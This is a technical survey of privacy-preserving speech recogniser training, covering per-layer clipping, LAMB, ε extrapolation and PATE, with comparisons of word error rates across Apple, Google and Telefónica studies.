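After averaging the noisy updates, the server has to decide how far to move each layer. It uses LAMB, which Azam and colleagues had run on the phones in their earlier study. Running it on the server avoids the extra memory on phones, which use plain gradient descent here. Leaving out a term that LAMB can use to keep parameters small, its rule for layer h is

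new θ_h = θ_h − η × (‖θ_h‖ / ‖u_h‖) × u_h

Here θ_h stands for the layer's parameters, u_h for the change that the Adam optimiser would make, η for the learning rate, and the double bars for length. The fraction in brackets, called the trust ratio, makes every layer move by the same proportion of its own length. With η = 0.002, a layer whose parameters have length 50 moves by 0.1, whether u_h has length 0.001 or 10. Without this rescaling, layers with tiny updates would hardly train.

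LAMB's advantage over Adam depends on whether training starts from a seed model. Without one, and with 8 LibriSpeech users per round, LAMB reached a word error rate of 17.5% on the harder test set, compared with 31.0% for Adam. With a seed model trained on Common Voice, the two were almost equal, at 10.3% and 10.5%. Pelikan and colleagues report that LAMB also does better than Adam with privacy noise and is less sensitive to its settings.

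The rescaling also explains why very strict clipping did no harm when no noise was added. The model trained just as well with C lowered to 0.00000001, because LAMB scaled the shrunken updates back up. It scales up noise in the same way, so it can't recover a layer's update once the noise is much larger than the update. Per-layer clipping has to prevent that beforehand. LAMB doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, since it only processes an average that is already noisy.

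### What the convergence proof covers

Pelikan and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the average squared length of the gradient during training. A gradient close to zero means that the model has settled at a point where small changes no longer help. The limit is a sum of several terms, where T is the number of rounds:

- **Optimisation:** the error left because training stops early. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.
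- **Varied data:** one term for differences between users and one for differences between batches of the same user's recordings. Both shrink in proportion to 1/T and grow with the number of training steps on each phone.
- **Privacy noise:** C² × σ² × the sum of R_h² × d_h over all layers, where R_h is the largest trust ratio allowed for layer h. This term does not shrink with more rounds.
- **Clipping:** the sum of M_h² / C_h² over all layers, where M_h is the largest gradient in layer h. It shrinks in proportion to 1/T.
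- **Uneven updates:** a similar sum that also grows with R_h and with how much the length of a layer's updates varies, both within one user's training and between users. It also shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

Raising C therefore reduces the damage from clipping but increases the damage from noise. Longer training reduces every term except the noise, but keeping ε fixed over more rounds requires more noise per round, so at some point further training does more harm than good.

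The result also suggests that per-layer limits help most when layers differ a lot, and the experiments support this. At the same noise level, per-layer clipping lowered the English WER by about ten points, but the French WER only from 16.2% to 16.0% and the German from 12.1% to 12.0%. The French and German models didn't have the imbalance between LayerNorm and the other layers. But the French and German simulations also used about 16% of all users in each round, compared with 3% for English, and the team couldn't rule this out as a cause.

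The proof doesn't predict a WER or show which way of dividing C is best. The clipping term alone would be smallest if C_h² were proportional to M_h, but neither of the tested versions divides C that way. The proof also relies on simplifications, such as turning off LAMB's momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates. The evidence for per-layer clipping therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

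### Word error rates with noise

All the models in the next table started from the 100-hour LibriSpeech seed model, which had a WER of 61.2% on Common Voice. Each training round used 1,024 users. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the average update, as a fraction of C.

| Noise level σ | Global clipping | Per-layer, uniform | Per-layer, by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9% | 19.1% | – |
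| 0.000001 | 26.7% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| 0.000003 | 31.1% | 21.2% | 20.4% |
| 0.00001 | – | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| 0.00003 | – | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| 0.0001 | – | 33.9% | – |

The noise is added to each of 255 million parameters, so even at σ = 0.000003, the noise across the whole model has a length of about 5% of C. With global clipping, this noise raised the WER from 18.9% to 31.1%. Per-layer clipping by size brought it down to 20.4%. In another run, with uniform per-layer clipping and about 17 times as much noise, the WER was 31.3%, about the same as with global clipping at the lower noise level.

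The reported losses of 1.3 and 4.6 points measure only the accuracy lost by adding noise, because they compare 20.4% and 23.7% with the 19.1% from federated training without noise. A company deciding whether to collect recordings on its servers would want to know the total accuracy lost by not collecting them, which is higher.

| Point of comparison | WER | Extra errors at σ = 0.000003 | Extra errors at σ = 0.00001 |
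|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training without noise | 19.1% | 1.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Central training | 17.8% | 2.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Central training with larger batches | 15.6% | 4.8 points | 8.1 points |

At the lower noise level, the private recogniser makes about 31% more errors than the best central model, and 52% more at the higher level. More tuning might close some of that gap, since the team largely reused settings from its noise-free experiments.

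Both private models are still far better than the seed model. A company with only 100 hours of audiobooks and no permission to collect users' speech would otherwise have to use the seed model, which has a WER of 61.2%.

A better seed model also makes the noise less harmful. With a seed model trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, the WER was 16.8% without noise, 17.8% at σ = 0.000003 and 19.7% at σ = 0.00001. The higher noise level raised the WER by 2.9 points, compared with 4.6 for the weaker seed model.

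### From 35,000 users to 70 million

In an average over S users, one person can change the result by at most C / S, while the noise has standard deviation σ × C. Dividing the second by the first gives the noise multiplier:

noise multiplier = σ × S

For σ = 0.000003 and 1,024 users, the multiplier is 0.003. The noise is only 0.3% of the most that one person can contribute, which is too little to hide anyone's contribution, and ε is about 120 million. With 204,800 users per round and the same noise level in the average, the multiplier rises to 0.614 because each person's share of the average is 200 times smaller.

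A larger population lowers ε further, since the server then selects a smaller share of the users in each round. Only the first row of the table describes a model the team trained with the listed number of users. The other rows use the WER measured with 1,024 users, on the assumption that it would stay the same. All values of ε are for δ = 10⁻⁹.

| Noise level σ | Users per round | Population | Noise multiplier | ε | WER |
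|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 1,024 | 34,753 | 0.003 | 120 million | 20.4% |
| 0.000003 | 204,800 | 69.5 million | 0.61 | 7.2 | 20.4% |
| 0.00001 | 204,800 | 69.5 million | 2.05 | 0.75 | 23.7% |
| 0.00001 | 204,800 | 7.0 million | 2.05 | 4.5 | 23.7% |
| 0.00002 | 102,400 | 3.5 million | 2.05 | 4.5 | 26.5% |
| 0.00003 | 51,200 | 1.7 million | 1.54 | 6.5 | 28.2% |
| 0.0001 | 10,240 | 347,530 | 1.02 | 13 | 33.9% |

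In the two rows with ε = 4.5, halving both the population and the number of users in each round means the noise level has to double to give the same guarantee, and the WER rises from 23.7% to 26.5%. With 70 million users, the higher noise level gives ε = 0.75, which is strong protection by the usual standards.

Pelikan and colleagues list ε as 1.3 for σ = 0.00002 with 51,200 users per round. This is probably a misprint, because other rows with the same multiplier, selection rate and number of rounds have ε = 13.

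### Would the error rate stay the same?

Pelikan and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating, a method McMahan and colleagues had used for language models. They lacked the computing power to simulate 204,800 users per round, since a single private run with 1,024 users took 32 graphics processors about 35 hours. They argue that the larger scale is realistic. Google's keyboard models have drawn on millions of users, and an earlier Apple project on recognising iconic scenes used 150,000 users per round.

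There are good reasons to think the WER would not get worse. The noise in the average stays the same by design, while averaging over 200 times as many people should give a more reliable estimate of how the model needs to change. Without noise, larger cohorts did lower the WER. The model would also train on more voices. Each user took part in about 59 rounds in the simulation, but would take part in only about six on average in a population of 70 million. Real phones could also train longer in each round than the ten steps allowed in the simulation.

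The weaker part of the assumption is that the additional users would resemble Common Voice's volunteers, whose recordings come with correct transcripts. A real system would have to train on users' corrections or another model's transcripts, and mistakes in either could raise the WER no matter how many people take part.

Phones would also have to transfer a lot of data. At four bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 1 GB, so a phone would transfer about 2 GB (1 GB each way) each time it took part. With 7 million users, each phone would take part in 59 rounds and transfer about 120 GB in total. With 70 million users, the total would be about 12 GB per phone. Using two bytes per parameter would halve these figures, and lower precision made no difference in the team's training runs. The phones would also need enough memory to train a model almost twice the size of the one Xiao and colleagues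 trained on real phones, where memory was already tight.

In Pelikan and colleagues' design, each phone adds a share of the noise. With 204,800 users and σ = 0.000003, that share is only about 0.14% of C on each parameter, far too little to protect a single update. They note that a real system also needs secure aggregation. They expect methods that don't depend on random selection of users, such as DP-FTRL, to need a somewhat larger population.

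### Languages with few speakers

Pelikan and colleagues call a population of 7 million realistic even for languages with little training data. They say the same about their French and German results, which assume about 16 million users, with 256,000 in each round. At a noise level of σ = 0.00001, the WER is 17.9% for French (ε = 1.9) and 13.9% for German (ε = 1.8), compared with 12.6% and 9.2% for central training. If only 1.5 million French speakers took part, ε would be 24 at the same noise level.

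But French and German have many millions of speakers, and the population in these calculations includes only people whose phones take part. Many languages have fewer than 7 million speakers in total, and Icelandic has fewer than 400,000. If nearly all Icelandic speakers took part, and the English results from these experiments held for Icelandic, both accuracy and privacy would be poor, with a WER of 33.9% and an ε of 13 (the last row of the table).

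A seed model trained on more speech would help. With a population of 1.7 million and ε = 6.5, training the seed model on 960 hours of audiobooks instead of 100 lowers the English WER from 28.2% to 22.2%. But a language with few speakers is also unlikely to have 960 hours of transcribed public recordings.

Apple researchers have tried other ways to handle small populations in models that predict text. *Population Expansion for Training Language Models with Private Federated Learning* notes that a small population makes the model less accurate and also slows training, because the server has to wait longer for enough phones to become available. The paper proposes enlarging the population through domain adaptation, which makes data from a different source useful for the task, and reports improvements of 13% to 30%. It is unclear whether this would work for speech.

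Organisations that already hold recordings could also train a model together. Before Apple's study, Shoemate, Jett and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Sotto Voce*, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. They describe three organisations that each have some recordings of Dari, a language spoken in Afghanistan, but too few to train a good recogniser. Legal and ethical risks prevent the organisations from sharing their recordings, so each computes gradients on its own data, clips the gradients and adds noise before sending them out.

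The prototype was a small network that sorts moments of speech into 9,096 senones, or classes of sounds in context, and not a full recogniser. The team trained it on 72 minutes of public LibriSpeech recordings from six speakers, then on three private sets. Two of these sets contained recordings of LibriSpeech readers, 19 in all. The third was half an hour of a lecture by one man, called JB, whose spontaneous classroom speech was chosen to differ from the other recordings.

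| Training data | Accuracy on LibriSpeech | Accuracy on JB |
|---|---|---|
| Public recordings only | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| Public and private recordings, no privacy | 47.1% | 46.0% |
| Public and private recordings, with noise | 38.6% | 22.0% |

Training on JB's speech without noise doubled the model's accuracy on it, so an observer could infer that he was in the training data. When noise was added, accuracy stayed about the same as before that training. Shoemate and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise protected against a practical membership attack, even though they allowed an ε of 100 per training step, far more than they would recommend for a real release.

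A simpler explanation is that the model learned almost nothing from the private recordings. On LibriSpeech, the private version of *Sotto Voce* gained only 0.6 of the 9.1 points the recordings could have added. The software also clipped each training example separately, so the privacy guarantee applied only to individual examples. With only 20 people in the private sets, hiding any one of them would probably have meant losing what the model could learn from the others. Shoemate and colleagues point out that this problem is common in speech, because datasets tend to contain many hours from a few people rather than short clips from millions.

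## Google's private training of large speech models

In 2024, two teams at Google measured how much accuracy a large speech recogniser loses when it is trained on recordings already on the company's servers, with clipping and noise added for differential privacy (DP). *Training Large ASR Encoders with Differential Privacy* (Chauhan and colleagues, 2024) covers pre-training, in which the encoder learns from audio alone. Liu and colleagues studied fine-tuning, in which the recogniser learns from transcribed speech. Liu and colleagues' best private model had a word error rate (WER) of 4.6% on LibriSpeech's easier test set and 8.1% on the harder one, compared with 1.9% and 3.4% without privacy.

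Both teams limit what the finished model reveals about a single recording. This doesn't protect the recordings from Google itself, and it guarantees almost nothing to a speaker who contributed many of them.

### How an encoder learns from audio alone

Both encoders learned through BEST-RQ, a method that Chiu, Qin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-supervised Learning with Random-projection Quantizer for Speech Recognition*. It is self-supervised, which means that the software makes its own exercises from the audio and needs no transcripts:

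1. The software picks random moments in a recording and replaces the 400 milliseconds after each one with noise. At the published settings, about a third of the audio disappears.
2. It gives every 40-millisecond piece of the original recording a label between 1 and 8,192.
3. The encoder receives the damaged recording and has to predict the labels of the missing pieces.

The labels come from random numbers that never change. The software multiplies the 320 audio features of a piece by a random matrix, which leaves 16 numbers. It scales these and 8,192 random vectors to length 1, then finds the closest vector. For example, with two numbers and three vectors, a piece might come out as (3, 4), which scales to (0.6, 0.8). If the vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the second is closest, so the label is 2.

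The labels have no meaning, but similar sounds tend to get the same one. To predict a missing label, the encoder has to learn which sounds usually occur together. After fine-tuning on LibriSpeech, Chiu and colleagues' model with 600 million parameters reached word error rates of 1.6% and 2.9% on the two test sets, about as good as the best earlier methods. Researchers still build on BEST-RQ, for example in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026).

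As Jagielski and colleagues showed, an encoder trained this way can still memorise names.

### Private pre-training

Chauhan and colleagues trained an encoder with 300 million parameters on LibriLight, a set of more than 60,000 hours of audiobooks that they treated as private. They then fine-tuned it without noise on LibriSpeech, which they treated as public.

Google's researchers first had to change how the encoder rescales its internal values. The usual method, batch normalisation, uses averages over all the recordings in a training step. Each recording then affects the gradients of the others, so clipping its own gradient no longer limits its influence on the model. The researchers switched to group normalisation, which uses only the recording's own values. With group normalisation and clipping but no noise, the word error rate was 2.21% on the easier test set and 4.29% on the harder one.

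Noise quickly made the encoder worse than useless. At a noise multiplier of 0.01, the WERs were 15.38% and 29.62%, while a recogniser with no pre-training at all reached 4.43% and 11.23%. Chauhan and colleagues made three changes to reduce the damage:

- **Public start.** They first trained without noise on a random 1% of LibriLight, which stands for a small amount of public audio.
- **Per-layer clipping.** They gave each layer its own limit according to its size, as Pelikan and colleagues had done.
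- **Layer freezing.** During the public start, they added up the squared gradients of every parameter and averaged them within each layer. They then froze the layers with the highest averages, up to 1% of all parameters, and trained the rest with noise.

The table shows the WER on the easier and harder test sets. Each column after the second adds one change to those before it.

| Noise multiplier | No changes | Public start | Per-layer clipping | Layer freezing |
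|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.57% / 5.98% | 3.82% / 7.65% | 2.78% / 5.90% | 2.67% / 5.74% |
| 0.001 | 3.54% / 8.31% | 4.03% / 8.62% | 2.85% / 6.02% | 2.81% / 5.89% |
| 0.005 | 10.98% / 22.62% | 6.34% / 13.88% | 3.78% / 8.09% | 3.19% / 7.17% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% / 29.62% | 8.16% / 17.42% | 100% / 100% | 3.78% / 8.41% |

In a shorter test at a noise multiplier of 0.001, freezing the layers with the largest gradients lowered the WER on the harder test set from 9.25% to 6.52%, even though those layers appear to need the most training. Freezing the other 99% of the parameters instead gave a WER of 8.66%.

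Training fewer parameters, the reason Chauhan and colleagues give for freezing, can't be why it works, because removing 1% of the parameters reduces the norm of the noise by only about half a percent. The frozen layers held biases and scaling terms, including those of the normalisation layers. A scaling term multiplies many values, so noise in it probably does far more damage than noise in an ordinary weight.

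### The audio needed for ε = 10

None of these experiments achieved ε = 10 on LibriLight itself, because the noise was far too small. Like Pelikan and colleagues, Chauhan and colleagues calculated ε for a larger training run and assumed that the WER would stay the same. They multiplied the size of the dataset, the number of recordings per step and the noise multiplier by the same factor.

| | 52 times larger | 530 times larger |
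|---|---|---|
| Hours of audio | 3.1 million | 32 million |
| Recordings per training step | 27,000 | 271,000 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| ε | 10 | 10 |
| δ | 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| WER, easier / harder | 3.78% / 8.41% | 2.81% / 5.89% |

The team set δ to n^(−1.1), where n is the number of recordings, so these values imply about 150 million recordings in the first case and 1.5 billion in the second. Even the smaller dataset has more than four times as much audio as Whisper was trained on. The actual pre-training took about a week. If computation grew in proportion to the number of recordings per step, the same hardware would need about a year for the smaller run and ten years for the larger.

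The assumption about accuracy has some support. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) uses the ratio of noise to batch size as a better guide to how well a model learns than the noise multiplier alone, and Chauhan and colleagues keep that ratio fixed. But the extra audio would have to be as suitable for training as LibriLight, and a company's recordings of short commands might not be. More computation can't replace the extra audio. When the team increased the number of recordings per step without adding audio, ε fell below 10 only at a noise multiplier of 0.1, where the encoder failed to learn.

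For the smaller dataset, private training added little to what the public data alone achieved. Training on the public 1% of LibriLight, with no private training afterwards, gave WERs of 3.88% and 8.94%. Private training on the whole collection improved these to 3.78% and 8.41%, closing about a tenth of the gap to training without noise. A company with 3 million hours of private recordings would have little reason to use them at this noise level. At the larger scale, private training closes about two thirds of the gap.

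### Training a small part of the model

Liu and colleagues pre-trained a larger encoder, with 600 million parameters, on LibriLight without adding noise for privacy. They then added a new decoder and fine-tuned the recogniser on LibriSpeech, which they treated as private. They compared training the whole recogniser with four methods that use less computation and leave most of the encoder unchanged.

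A typical layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights and adds a list of numbers called biases. A layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and puts out 1,000 has a million weights and 1,000 biases. The cheaper methods train far fewer:

- An **adapter** is a small network inserted into each block of the encoder. It might squeeze 1,000 numbers down to 8 and expand them to 1,000 again, which takes 16,000 weights.
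- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** leaves the original grid alone and adds a correction, the product of a 1,000 × 8 grid and an 8 × 1,000 grid. This also takes 16,000 weights.
- **Random projection**, Liu and colleagues' variant of LoRA, trains only one of these two grids and leaves the other at its random starting values.
- **Bias-only tuning**, also known as BitFit, trains the 1,000 biases.

All four also train the decoder.

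The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so training fewer parameters leaves less noise for the same signal. Bias-only tuning trains 0.4% of the parameters according to the study's arXiv version and 2.9% according to its workshop version, which would make the noise about one-sixteenth or one-sixth as long as in full fine-tuning.

Under the standard calculation, this improves accuracy but not the privacy guarantee. *DP-SAPF* (2026), a study of image models, proves that full fine-tuning and LoRA have the same ε and δ if the clipping limit, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps are the same. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) finds that random projections can lower ε further in some cases, because they hide part of the gradient.

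### Word error rates at ε = 10

Without noise, full fine-tuning did best and bias-only tuning worst. With noise and the same number of training steps, bias-only tuning did best, at 7.8% and 10.9%.

The methods that need less computation also use less memory, so Liu and colleagues could use more recordings per training step in the same computing time, about 31 hours on Google's TPU chips. The WERs below are for the easier and harder test sets.

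| Method | WER without privacy | WER at ε = 10, equal computation | Recordings per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.9% / 3.4% | 9.2% / 12.4% | 512 |
| Adapters | 1.9% / 3.5% | 6.0% / 9.2% | 4,096 |
| LoRA | 1.9% / 3.5% | 7.0% / 9.9% | 6,144 |
| Random projection | 2.0% / 3.5% | 8.5% / 11.3% | 1,024 |
| Bias-only tuning | – | 6.1% / 9.1% | 2,048 |

The number of trained parameters can't explain all of this. Random projection trains about half as many encoder parameters as LoRA but makes more errors, and adapters are as good as bias-only tuning. The choice of layers also matters. In one comparison on the harder test set, LoRA had a WER of 12.94% when Liu and colleagues added it to the feed-forward (MLP) layers and 15.60% when they added it to the attention layers, the usual choice for language models.

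Bias-only tuning failed completely until the team froze the biases of the normalisation layers. Chauhan and colleagues also got better results by freezing normalisation terms, and in Apple's model these layers had unusually large updates. Normalisation layers seem to need special treatment in private speech training, though the best treatment may depend on the model.

Averaging the gradients of two altered copies of each recording before clipping gave a smaller gain, lowering the word error rate of bias-only tuning on the harder test set from 9.1% to 8.6%. Using four copies hurt accuracy overall because it left time for fewer training steps.

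### Starting from synthetic speech

The new decoder starts with random parameters, so during private training it has to learn even the basic link between sounds and letters from noisy updates. Liu and colleagues tried to teach it some of this beforehand with synthetic speech, which is not a recording of any person. They had a speech synthesiser read 20,000 sequences of seven random words in four voices. They trained the recogniser on this speech for 3,000 steps without noise, then tuned only its bias terms on LibriSpeech with noise.

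The word error rate fell from 6.1% to 4.6% on the easier test set and from 9.1% to 8.1% on the harder one. The recogniser still made about 2.4 times as many errors as the one trained without privacy protection.

The experiment was flawed because its random words came from the transcripts of the harder test set. Liu and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in those transcripts and assumed that the list was public knowledge. The test set contains only about five hours of speech, or perhaps 50,000 words counting repeats, so the list probably includes nearly every word in it. The recogniser could therefore have been trained on rare words and names that also appeared in the test.

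This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The WER fell by 25% in relative terms on the easier test set, which did not supply the word list, and by only 11% on the harder one. Using a word list from unrelated books would have settled the question. The study also gives no WER for a recogniser trained only on synthetic speech, so it is unclear how much the private recordings contributed.

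### What ε = 10 means for someone with 100 recordings

Liu and colleagues' privacy guarantee covers only a single recording, but LibriSpeech's readers contributed about 120 each on average, so a typical reader needs protection for more than 100 recordings at once.

The guarantee for a group of recordings follows from removing them one at a time. Let p₀ be the probability of some result with all of Ana's recordings in the dataset, p₁ the probability after removing one, and p₂ after removing two. The definition of differential privacy gives

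p₀ ≤ e^ε × p₁ + δ and p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₂ + δ

Putting the second into the first gives

p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) × p₂ + (e^ε + 1) × δ

So ε doubles, and δ grows by a factor of e^ε + 1, or about 22,000 for ε = 10. For k recordings, *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021) gives a slightly tighter conversion than the usual one. It multiplies ε by k and δ by (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). The table applies this conversion to Liu and colleagues' values.

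| Recordings by one person | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0000035 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 30 | Above 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | Above 1 |

Once δ reaches 1, the definition allows anything, including publishing the recordings, so the formal protection is gone with the third recording. The protection is weak even for one recording, because a δ of 0.0000035 is only slightly below one divided by the number of recordings, and the usual advice is to stay well below that value.

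A better proof would lower δ but not ε. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives an exact method for groups that avoids the rapid growth of δ. But its lower bound shows that the true ε for k recordings is at least k times the value for one. Ana's ε is therefore still at least 1,000, and the factor e^ε in her guarantee has at least 435 digits. To give her an ε of 10, the training would need an ε of at most 0.1 per recording, which would require much more noise.

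Developers can also define the privacy guarantee per person from the start, as Pelikan and colleagues did. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) describes a version of DP-SGD for language models that averages each user's gradients before clipping, so the noise only has to mask one bounded contribution per user.

Real attacks may be much less successful than this calculation allows. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), researchers planted canaries in the training data of text models, repeating each up to 50 times. At per-example ε values of 3, 5 and 8, they extracted none of the canaries, and their membership test did no better than chance. Someone with 50 recordings may therefore have more protection than the calculation suggests. But a speaker's voice is present in every recording, even when the words differ, and tests on text models can't show how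 much of that voice a speech recogniser would retain.

### Private recordings in the public data

Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the recordings used in pre-training, so the model could still leak them. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that developers shouldn't describe such models as privacy-preserving when the "public" pre-training data comes from the web, because people may not have meant to publish it, or not for this purpose.

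Omitting public pre-training can nevertheless greatly reduce a private model's accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues report that a private ImageNet classifier pre-trained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% accuracy at ε = 1, while the best one without such pre-training reached 39.4% at ε = 8.

The public and private data in Liu and colleagues' experiment overlap, a problem that Jagielski and colleagues had to work around in their attack. LibriLight and LibriSpeech both come from LibriVox, a site where volunteers publish audiobooks. *Libri-Light* (Kahn, Rivière and colleagues, 2019) describes removing the speakers in LibriSpeech's development and test sets from LibriLight, but not those in its training set. The encoder had therefore already trained, without noise, on audio from many of the people whose recordings the noise was supposed to protect.

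This weakens both the privacy and the accuracy results. The ε of 10 doesn't limit what the encoder learned about those readers beforehand, and Jagielski and colleagues extracted names from an encoder with the same size, training method and pre-training data. The encoder was also already unusually well matched to the voices and style of its private data, so a hospital that starts with an encoder trained on audiobooks and fine-tunes it on doctors' dictation would probably lose more accuracy.

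Chauhan and colleagues used the same two collections with the roles reversed, so LibriLight was private and LibriSpeech public. Some of the audio they protected during pre-training was used again in fine-tuning, without noise. These choices make sense for comparing training methods on standard data, but neither finished model would protect a LibriVox reader. A company with no public audio would need noise in both stages. If each stage had an ε of 10, a recording used in both would have a total ε of up to 20.

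Tramèr and colleagues also object that large models often have to run in the cloud. A recogniser with 600 million parameters takes up about 2.4 GB, and if that is too much for a phone, users have to send their new recordings to a server.

### Teachers that vote

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) adds noise to a model's labels instead of its gradients. *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) describes the general method:

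1. The developer divides the private data into separate parts and trains one model, a teacher, on each.
2. The teachers vote on the correct label for each example in a public dataset.
3. Software adds noise to the vote counts and picks the label with the highest count.
4. A new model, the student, trains on the public examples with these labels. Only the student is released.

Suppose ten teacher models classify a sound in a public recording, and seven label it "m" and three "n". The added noise might change the counts to 6.2 and 4.1, so the student model is trained to label the sound "m". If the developer divides the private data by speaker, each person's recordings go to only one teacher, and removing them could change only one vote. PATE can then protect a whole person without converting a per-recording guarantee into a per-person one, which would make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

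PATE is difficult to apply to speech because every answer uses up some privacy, and one recording needs many labels. It is also hard to choose the number of teachers. With more teachers, each vote counts for less and is easier to hide, but each teacher has less speech to learn from.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested the method on English in *An Experimental Study on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensemble Learning*. They trained 15 teachers on 800 hours of LibriSpeech and used the other 160 hours as public audio. The teachers output probabilities for each possible label instead of single votes. For one type of recogniser, the student's WER was 26.2% to 27.5% lower in relative terms than that of a model trained with DP-SGD. All the models still became much less accurate at ε of 10 or below.

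*An Ensemble Teacher-Student Learning Approach with Poisson Sub-sampling* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes ten teacher models trained on 178 hours of Mandarin speech. In a new variant, each teacher trained on a random sample of the private data instead of a separate part of it. The table shows character error rates, which count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

| Training | Character error rate at ε = 8 |
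|---|---|
| Without privacy | 6.34% |
| DP-SGD | 19.89% |
| PATE | 14.24% |
| Teachers with random samples | 9.73% |

Random samples can overlap, so one recording may influence several teachers. The privacy guarantee then depends on how the samples are drawn, rather than on each recording affecting at most one vote.

Both PATE experiments used values of δ that are far too large. The English study set it to 0.001, which in the worst case would allow about 230 of the roughly 234,000 private recordings to leak in full. The Mandarin study set it to 0.02, which would allow one recording in fifty to leak. The comparisons with DP-SGD suggest that PATE was a promising alternative in 2022, but the DP-SGD models didn't have the large pre-trained encoder or the more efficient tuning methods that Liu and colleagues used two years later.

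### Research since 2024

Liu and colleagues' WERs of 4.6% and 8.1% still appear to be the best published for a recogniser trained centrally at ε = 10. Most newer work on differential privacy for speech addresses other problems. Pelikan and colleagues and Luque and colleagues combine differential privacy with federated learning. *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* (2026) also uses a teacher and a student, but it adds the noise while training the teacher, and its models classify recordings by the speaker's gender instead of transcribing them.

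Other papers, including *DP-VOXLET*, add the noise to the speech itself, so that a company could share recordings and not just a model. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) added noise to a voiceprint and had a synthesiser speak with the altered voice. Changing the amount of noise affected the measured privacy only when ε was above about 2,600. At lower values the synthesiser often failed to stop and produced generic speech, probably because the noisy voiceprints no longer resembled any voice it had learned.

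## Telefónica's private training of speech models joined to language models

In September 2026, Luque and colleagues at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica reported using federated learning, with clipping and noise, to train speech recognisers in which a language model writes the transcript. They found that setting each layer's clipping limit according to the layer's size, which had worked well in Apple's benchmark, can make such a recogniser much less accurate. In one system, the word error rate (WER) was 18.4% without privacy measures, 19.6% with a single limit for the whole update, and 30.5% with limits based on layer size. Their method, which gives the audio and language parts separate clipping budgets, had a WER of 19.9%. The study doesn't report ε, but its settings imply a value far above 10.

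### A language model as the decoder

A recogniser of this kind has three parts:

1. The encoder turns audio into internal representations, as in other recognisers.
2. The connector, also called a projector, shortens this sequence and converts it into the form in which the language model represents text.
3. The language model, which has already trained on large amounts of text, writes the transcript piece by piece.

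The encoder's output is usually much longer than the transcript, and processing all of it would take too much computation, so the connector has to shorten it (*Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing*, 2026). Telefónica's connector halves the length by joining neighbouring outputs in pairs.

Speech models joined to language models are now among the most accurate recognisers. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognisers, and in March 2026 at least six of the ten best for English used a language model as the decoder. The best recogniser with a CTC decoder ranked 34th, but it ran about ten times as fast as IBM's Granite Speech 4.0, the highest-ranked system known to use a language model.

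### 316 speakers in eight languages

Luque and colleagues tested three systems. Two join the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper to a small language model, either TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) or EuroLLM (1.7 billion parameters, trained on many European languages). The third, Voxtral-Mini-3B, came with all three parts already trained together.

The recordings were 686 hours of audiobooks in eight languages, and each of the 316 readers was one client. In each of 40 rounds, about 94 clients made ten training passes over their own recordings, updating only the connector and small LoRA adapters in the encoder and language model. Each client clipped its update to a length of at most 1, and the server added noise with a multiplier of 0.1.

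English had 256 of the 316 readers but only 15% of the audio. All 25.7 hours of Polish came from one person. A small ε would require hiding that reader's whole contribution, and therefore nearly everything the model could learn about Polish from these recordings.

Federated training raised the word error rate (WER) even without added noise. In a companion benchmark with the same readers, *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (Luque, Sant and López, 2026) reports a WER of 14.2% for Whisper with TinyLlama after federated training, compared with 7.2% after central training. The WER rose only from 6.1% to 7.5% for French, which had 252 hours of audio, but from 11.0% to 27.0% for Dutch, which had 13 hours. Differences between the clients explain only part of the gap, because the WER was still 12.8% when the team mixed the recordings at random.

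Neither study reports how well Whisper does with its own decoder. An unmodified Whisper Large v3 averages a 4.8% word error rate on Srivastav and colleagues' tests in five of the eight languages. Those tests include other recordings as well as audiobooks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a company might get better transcripts from a recogniser it can download.

### Why limits based on size failed

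Luque and colleagues report that the encoder holds 73% of the parameters that clients train in the TinyLlama system. Setting clipping limits by parameter count therefore gives the encoder 73% of the squared clipping budget. But each language-model adapter changed by about ten times as much as each encoder adapter, so the encoder's limits were far larger than its updates needed, while clipping shrank the language model's updates too much.

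The table shows the effect on a hypothetical client's update with a length of 0.2 in the encoder and 4 in the language model and connector together, similar to the lengths in the early rounds. Each of these two parts counts as a single layer.

| Clipping method | Encoder limit | Language model limit | Encoder update after clipping | Language model update after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit of 1 for everything | – | – | 0.05 | 1.00 |
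| Limits by size | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Separate budgets, 5% for the encoder | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The noise is the same in all three cases, but limits based on size roughly halve the language model's update, so the noise is about twice as large relative to that update.

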